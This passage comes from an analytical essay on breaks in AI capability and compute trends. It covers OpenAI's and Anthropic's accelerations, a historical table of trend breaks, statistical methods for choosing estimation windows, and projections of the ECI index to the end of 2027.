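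The hypothesis could still hold if something else replaced reinforcement learning as the source of the boost. At OpenAI, pretraining is a plausible candidate, because pretraining loss began to fall quickly just as the boost from reinforcement learning should have been fading. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes the bend to OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, OpenAI released a model internally named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. OpenAI could then use the compute it had accumulated for several larger runs in quick succession.

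If gw is right, neither half of OpenAI's curve shows the normal pace. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of 0.04 a year, about twice as fast as before the bend and a quarter as fast as after it. gw treats this explanation as the default until someone offers a better one, but doesn't claim it is proven. It fits what is publicly known about OpenAI, but the compute behind each model isn't public. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the bend came from larger runs.

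It is still odd that capability didn't speed up along with the fall in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a reason METR suggested on 5 December. Models differ in how well they use several output tokens, but loss measures only how well they predict one token at a time. The gains of 2024 and 2025 may have come largely from models learning to use long answers, and those of 2026 more from better prediction. Together, these gains could look like a steady trend even though their causes had changed. METR calls this a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports.

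Companies may also have gone through the change at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist argued in late 2026 that the 2024 break occurred only at OpenAI. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled and its models took the lead, so the pace at the industry's frontier doubled too. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suggests that both breaks came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later.

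This would explain why the record kept rising after OpenAI's boost should have weakened, but it doesn't fit all of the evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 7.6 AECI points over its predecessor in early 2025 with no change in loss, so post-training was already producing large gains at Anthropic months before its trend broke. A change of slope in late 2025 would then need a further increase in reinforcement learning, which Anthropic has published no figures to confirm.

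### AI-assisted research as a further cause

The other proposed explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that AI had begun to speed up AI research. This can't explain the 2024 break because, as nostalgebraist notes, coding agents weren't yet good enough to make much difference. It could explain a second break, a possibility METR examined in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They were judging the speed of progress, and AI assistance is only one possible reason for a speedup. Anthropic said the evidence it withheld could help competitors move faster, and even the researchers at both organisations who saw it are very uncertain how to interpret it.

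A larger model could explain part of the change. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best models gained 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview, the first of a new and larger family, was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7, which came out soon afterwards, was only one point above the trend. If AI assistance had already made all of Anthropic's research much faster, Opus 4.7 should have been further above it.

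dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph to test this idea. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. The same graph can therefore support a doubling of the pace or a jump with a smaller speed-up. Some of the points also seem to be different versions of the same pretrained model, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

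The best public evidence that AI was helping is the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and agents may well write more code than people would for the same job.

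Doubling what researchers can do also doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. They still have to share limited compute for experiments and the final training run, and AI assistance doesn't supply more chips. A fair test of AI's effect on progress would compare companies or periods that differ in their use of AI but not in compute. Anthropic has started to publish two of the necessary figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: the share of its research that AI performs and how it divides its compute. So far these cover only one company at one point in time, without the earlier figures needed to see what changed when its progress sped up.

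## What the earlier breaks imply for extrapolating from reasoning models

The table below compares six earlier breaks with the two recent ones. The last column shows the number of years between each break and the first published estimate that later data confirmed.

| Date of break | Series | Type | First estimate of new rate | Later estimate | Years until estimate settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
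| 2010–2012 | Compute, notable models | Slope change (faster) | 11.5x a year (2018, largest runs only) | 4.1x–4.4x | About 12 |
| 2012 | ImageNet error | Mainly slope change (faster) | 36% fall a year (the 2012 result) | 40% fall a year to 2015 | 1–3, in hindsight |
| Late 2015 | Compute, large-scale models | Level shift, perhaps a new branch | 2.2x–2.3x a year (2022) | 4x–5x, with a new definition of the frontier | About 9 |
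| 2016–2018 | Size of language models | Slope change (faster) | 3x–16x a year (2021) | About 1.05x since 2021 | Never |
| 2016–2019 | Compute, frontier models | Slope change (slower) | Under 1.5x a year (2021) | About 4.2x | About 6 |
| 2019–2021 | Compute, largest language models | Slope change (slower) | 5.0x a year (2024) | 5x | At most 4 |
| 2023–2024 | ECI | Slope change with a small jump | 15.5 points a year (2025) | 14.2 points | Too early to tell |
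| 2024 | METR time horizon | Slope change (faster) | Doubling every 3–5 months (2025) | Every 3–4 months | Too early to tell |

Some of these waits are long only because nobody measured the trend sooner. In hindsight, a fit to data on notable models up to 2016 already gives growth of 4.8x a year, close to the current figure.

### A new trend can last a decade

The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.4x a year since 2010, and models released after the first analysis kept roughly to that rate. No other trend in the table has a record that long. The 5x rate for the largest language models has lasted about six years.

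Model size is the clearest contrary case within AI, and more extreme ones exist outside it. Grace describes how Egyptian builders raised the record height for a structure from about 13 metres to 146.5 metres in roughly a century, with five successively taller pyramids, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

Growth in compute probably lasted because developers could achieve it in several ways, whereas adding parameters was only one way to use compute. The ECI is more like compute in this respect, since a model can score higher through pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. This is a reason to expect the ECI trend to outlast any single method.

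But a developer with enough money can order ten times as many chips and know roughly how much compute they will supply, whereas no one can order a 14-point gain in ECI. Capability is also harder to keep measuring, because tests run out of difficult questions, while a count of operations has no upper limit. A capability trend can therefore become impossible to track while it continues, as happened with METR's older tasks in 2026.

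### Early estimates mislead when their window contains the jump

AlphaGo Zero distorted early estimates of compute growth, including OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, whereas AlexNet's jump was a good guide to the next few years of progress in image recognition. Almost every ImageNet team had switched to deep learning within a year, so AlexNet's result began a faster trend, while AlphaGo Zero's compute record stood for years. Other developers' response to reasoning models looks more like their response to AlexNet. By the end of February 2025, less than six months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all released their own. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both score higher than o1-mini.

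A larger jump also distorts a fitted trend more. If data points are evenly spaced over T years and the series jumps by J halfway through, the jump adds 1.5 × J/T to the slope of a single fitted line. The ECI jumped by about 4.7 points when reasoning models arrived, which would add nearly 2 points a year to the slope in a four-year window centred on that date. That error is noticeable, but the jump is equivalent to only about four months of progress at the new pace. The jump in the compute record was much larger. In 2015–2016, the largest training runs moved at least 100-fold above the trend set by earlier records, equivalent to about three years of growth at 4x to 5x a year.

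An input can jump so far because one company can multiply its spending on a single project. An index that averages many tests is harder to move. The ECI line for reasoning models also starts after the jump, so the jump can't inflate its slope.

### Catch-up growth slows on reaching a limit

The training compute of language models grew unusually fast until about 2020, when they caught up with the largest systems in other fields. Growth in frontier compute as a whole may have slowed around 2018 for a related reason, the end of a compute overhang, though the evidence for this is weaker.

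Reasoning models have so far been a counterexample. Reinforcement learning began with a small share of training compute, and growth in the compute it used must have slowed as that share rose. But the ECI kept rising at about the same pace.

A forecaster in 2018 could have anticipated the limit on language-model compute by plotting the largest language models against the largest AI systems of any kind and estimating when the gap would close. Capability has no equivalent limit. The compute limit applies to only one of its inputs, and developers can turn to another when that input stops growing quickly. The precedent is therefore a good reason to expect growth in reinforcement-learning compute to slow, but a much weaker reason to expect capability gains to slow at the same time.

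### Break dates stay uncertain by a year or more

The interval for the date of the 2018 slowdown spans almost three years, and the one for the 2020 slowdown is nearly as wide. The interval for the recent break in the ECI covers 17 months. Jumps are easier to date because a single system can mark them, as AlphaGo did for training compute in late 2015.

Uncertainty about the date of a break matters for extrapolation because the date determines which models are included in the fit. METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. Starting the fit in 2024 instead gives 89 days, which is below that interval, so here moving the start by a year has a larger effect than sampling error.

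Better records could settle the date of a break in an input such as chips, since a company knows when it started buying more of them. They might not settle the date of a break in capability. Reinforcement learning, longer answers and written reasoning all became common over the same few months, so the recent change may not have a single date.

### A small sample chosen in hindsight

The table's eight rows contain far fewer than eight independent cases. The compute series share a database and many systems, and the ECI and METR's time horizons cover many of the same models.

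Even six independent cases would be very few. If four of six new trends had lasted at least five years, a 90% interval for the underlying share that last that long would run from 27% to 94%, which is compatible with most new trends failing early or with nearly all of them surviving.

The list of past breaks was also chosen in hindsight, so it leaves out false alarms. People rarely write about a benchmark on which progress seemed to speed up for six months and then returned to normal. Without such cases, new trends look more likely to last than they are.

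Technologies outside AI add cases but don't solve this problem. In AI Impacts' collection, the airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year before a jump in 1956 and by 129 a year afterwards. Book production in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. So a new rate can outlast the event that started it, but we can't tell from these examples how often that happens, because AI Impacts didn't choose its trends at random.

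### How much old data to use

Economists face the same problem when a relationship in their data changes. The usual solution is to discard everything from before the break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this isn't always best. The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

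Noise is the scatter that no forecast can remove. Data from before a break add bias because they come from a different relationship, but they can reduce the variance of the estimate by enlarging the sample. Pesaran and Timmermann prove that the best share of pre-break data to include is larger when the break is small, when few observations have followed it, and when the data became noisier at the break.

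The variance of a fitted slope is

variance of slope = s² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where s is the typical scatter of the points around the line, tᵢ is the date of each point and t̄ is the average date. Points far from the average date reduce the variance most, so a longer series helps more than extra points within the same period. If models arrive at a steady rate, doubling the length of the series cuts the variance to about an eighth.

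Applying the formula to the record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's September data gives the following.

| Records used | Period covered | Slope (points per year) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3, to March 2025 | 7 months | 14.5 | −15 to 44 |
| First 6, to August 2025 | 11 months | 14.0 | 10.8 to 17.3 |
| All 13, to June 2026 | 21 months | 14.2 | 13.1 to 15.3 |

The slope hardly changed, but a forecaster in March 2025 had no good reason to trust it, because fitting a line's two parameters to three points leaves almost no information for estimating the scatter. The last interval is probably too narrow, because it ignores errors that many scores share and the effects of refitting the index.

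A simplified version of the trade-off shows when the old rate would have been useful. Suppose a forecaster averages the old and new slopes to estimate the current one. The weight on the old slope that minimizes the expected squared error is

weight = v_new / (v_new + v_old + d²)

where v_new and v_old are the variances of the two estimated slopes and d is the true difference between the slopes. If the old rate was 10.8 points a year, the estimate without GPT-4, the best weight on it was about 43% in March 2025 and 3% by June 2026. (The March figure borrows the scatter from all 13 models.) If the old rate was 6.4, the weight fell from 13% to less than 1%.

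By now, the old data add almost nothing to an estimate of the current pace. In practice the forecaster doesn't know d either, which limits how useful such a calculation is. Pesaran and Timmermann tested several methods on simulated data, running each experiment 5,000 times. Their method for calculating the trade-off did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break, because it relied on poor estimates of the break's date and size. When the break was small, averaging forecasts from many different windows often worked better than trying to locate the break.

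Their theory also assumes that no further break occurs before the forecast date. Whether one will occur is the main uncertainty for the ECI. The old pace still matters because capability might return to it, and the slope formula can't give the probability of that.

### Three projections to the end of 2027

Epoch AI's line reaches about 170 at the end of 2026. The table extends it for a year at three rates, first from that value and then from 174, the record Claude Fable 5.2 set on 9 November.

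| Growth (points per year) | End of 2027, from 170 at the end of 2026 | End of 2027, from 174 on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (recent pace) | 184 | 190 |
| 10.5 (a quarter slower) | 180.5 | 186 |
| 6 (old pace) | 176 | 181 |

The middle rate has some basis in the compute record. Frontier compute grew 6.9x a year in pre-GPT-3 data, and Epoch AI's preferred estimate for the years since 2018 is 4.2x, a slope about a quarter lower on a log scale. Language-model compute slowed by at least 30% on the same scale. Neither series returned to the pre-2010 pace. The evidence for a full return to the old rate is weaker and comes mainly from model size, which ended up growing more slowly than before its break. Because compute is an input, these trends are only a loose guide to how far capability growth might fall.

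The projections from 170 span eight points. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record at the end of 2026 is already wider, spanning about ten points, from 166.2 to 176.3. It allows for errors in the scores, uncertainty about the trend line and the scatter of models around it, but not for a new break.

If both ends of the interval keep moving as they did in the December part of Epoch AI's forecast, the interval will run from about 179 to 193 at the end of 2027. A score of 176 would then be a clear sign that the trend had changed, but 180.5 would not. The record would be below the interval by about mid-2027 if it grew at the old pace, but not until about mid-2028 if it grew a quarter more slowly than the recent pace.

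An extrapolation depends almost as much on its starting point as on its slope. A record of 181 at the end of 2027 could mean that growth had slowed by a quarter from the fitted line, or that it had returned to the old pace after Fable 5.2. Part of the difference between 170 and 174 comes from refitting the index. A fair check in late 2027 would therefore recalculate the old and new models' scores together, then measure growth between them.

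### Which trend forecasters use

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the long trend. They assume that METR's time horizon and the compute used for research and development both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. That efficiency improves as developers spend compute on experiments, although new ideas may become harder to find. It follows that

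growth of time horizon = c × growth of compute

where both growth rates are on a log scale and c is a constant. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves as well.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share nearly the same algorithms. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and one shared slope explained 91% of the variation. The relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

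One forecast, based on OpenAI's own spending projections, is that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. For 80% success, the delay is seven years.

The later data undermine their assumption of constant growth. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024 without a matching change in training compute, so c has not stayed constant unless growth in experimental compute sped up enough to make up the difference. Slower compute growth could still slow progress, but from a faster starting rate. Halving compute growth would lengthen a doubling time of seven months to 14, and METR's post-2023 doubling time of 4.3 months to 8.6.

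Other forecasters have moved towards the recent trend. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo shortened the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened it to 4.5. They cited METR's revised tasks and new models that had kept to the faster trend since 2024. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's date also moved because he reduced the time horizon that such an AI would need from three years to one.

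In a later update, the AI Futures Project set its model to start from an ECI score of 161, rising at the recent pace of 15 points a year. The model then lets the pace change as compute grows and AI takes over more research. The forecasters no longer rely on time horizons alone, but also extrapolate AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

They don't extend every recent trend at its full rate. Anthropic's revenue had grown 10x a year for several years, but they assume growth of 5x to 7x. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the extra speed from AI was doubling about every two months. Correcting for Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-run ECI trend, lengthened this to 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo chose five months. The correction treats a model above the trend as partly a one-off, which OpenAI's 2018 compute estimate did not do.

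METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, 2026) avoids having to choose a time-horizon trend. Kwa found that one assumption in the AI Futures Project's earlier model, about whether growth in the time horizon speeds up, could move its date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model assumes that software efficiency is growing 5x a year in January 2026, and that compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development in 2032. Kwa would like to test the model on earlier data but doubts that this is feasible, because AI did very little of this work before 2025.

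Some people did not change their minds as soon as the faster trend appeared. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought the year's data made a fast doubling time more credible, but gave more weight to the absence of unusually fast progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a later change of view. Two models had exceeded expectations, which was not much evidence because some variation is normal. The next models did so again, which was harder to dismiss as noise.

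### Continuation, slowdown or further acceleration

The main reason to expect the trend to continue is that extrapolating it has worked so far. The rate estimated in December 2025 predicted the next half-year well, and the slope fitted to the first six reasoning records was almost the same as the slope fitted to all 13. The pace also held through a probable shift in its causes at OpenAI, from post-training towards better pretraining.

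A trend can look steady until shortly before it slows. METR says it doesn't fit an S-shaped curve to its time horizons because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling. Forecasters therefore can't infer how long the trend will last from the absence of a slowdown so far. Two years of good forecasts is also a short record, given that it took six years for the growth rate of frontier compute to become clear.

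Those who expect a slowdown can point to limits on chips, money and the length of training runs. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Developers may have to choose between answering customers' questions and training new models. The catch-up argument still has some force, because pretraining can't provide an unusual boost indefinitely.

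These limits may not affect 2027, though. In the spending projections that Whitfill and colleagues use, OpenAI's compute growth slows only from about 2028, and Kwa assumes the current pace until 2029. Carey's cost limits from 2018 were also a poor guide to timing. The 2024 break happened without any visible break in training compute, so compute is an unreliable guide to when the next one will happen. The evidence for a slowdown is therefore stronger for the end of the decade than for the next year.

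The strongest evidence for further acceleration is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in the year to October 2026. Fable 5.2's score adds a little support. Epoch AI's April comparison is also consistent with acceleration, since several curves that keep getting steeper predicted held-out data about as well as two straight lines. A trend that has broken once can also break again. Of the 20 trends in which AI Impacts found a jump of at least ten years, 14 had more than one, although many of those series cover centuries.

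The usual explanation for a further acceleration is that AI now speeds up AI research. Kwa's model shows why the effect on progress could be modest at first. Research output in the model is proportional to

(human labour / (1 − f))^α × compute^ζ

where f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and α and ζ measure how much extra labour and compute help. At f = 50%, people can concentrate on half the tasks, so their effective labour doubles. But Kwa's ranges imply a value of α between about 0.1 and 0.35. Doubling effective labour then raises research output by only 7% to 27% if compute stays the same.

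The effect grows as AI automates more of the work. Going from 50% to 99% automation multiplies effective labour by 50, which raises output by a factor of 1.5 to 4. How soon that could happen depends on how easily AI takes over the remaining tasks, and Kwa's values for this are educated guesses. Earlier breaks in the compute and benchmark records can't help estimate these values, because the technology didn't do much of the research that improved it in any of those cases.
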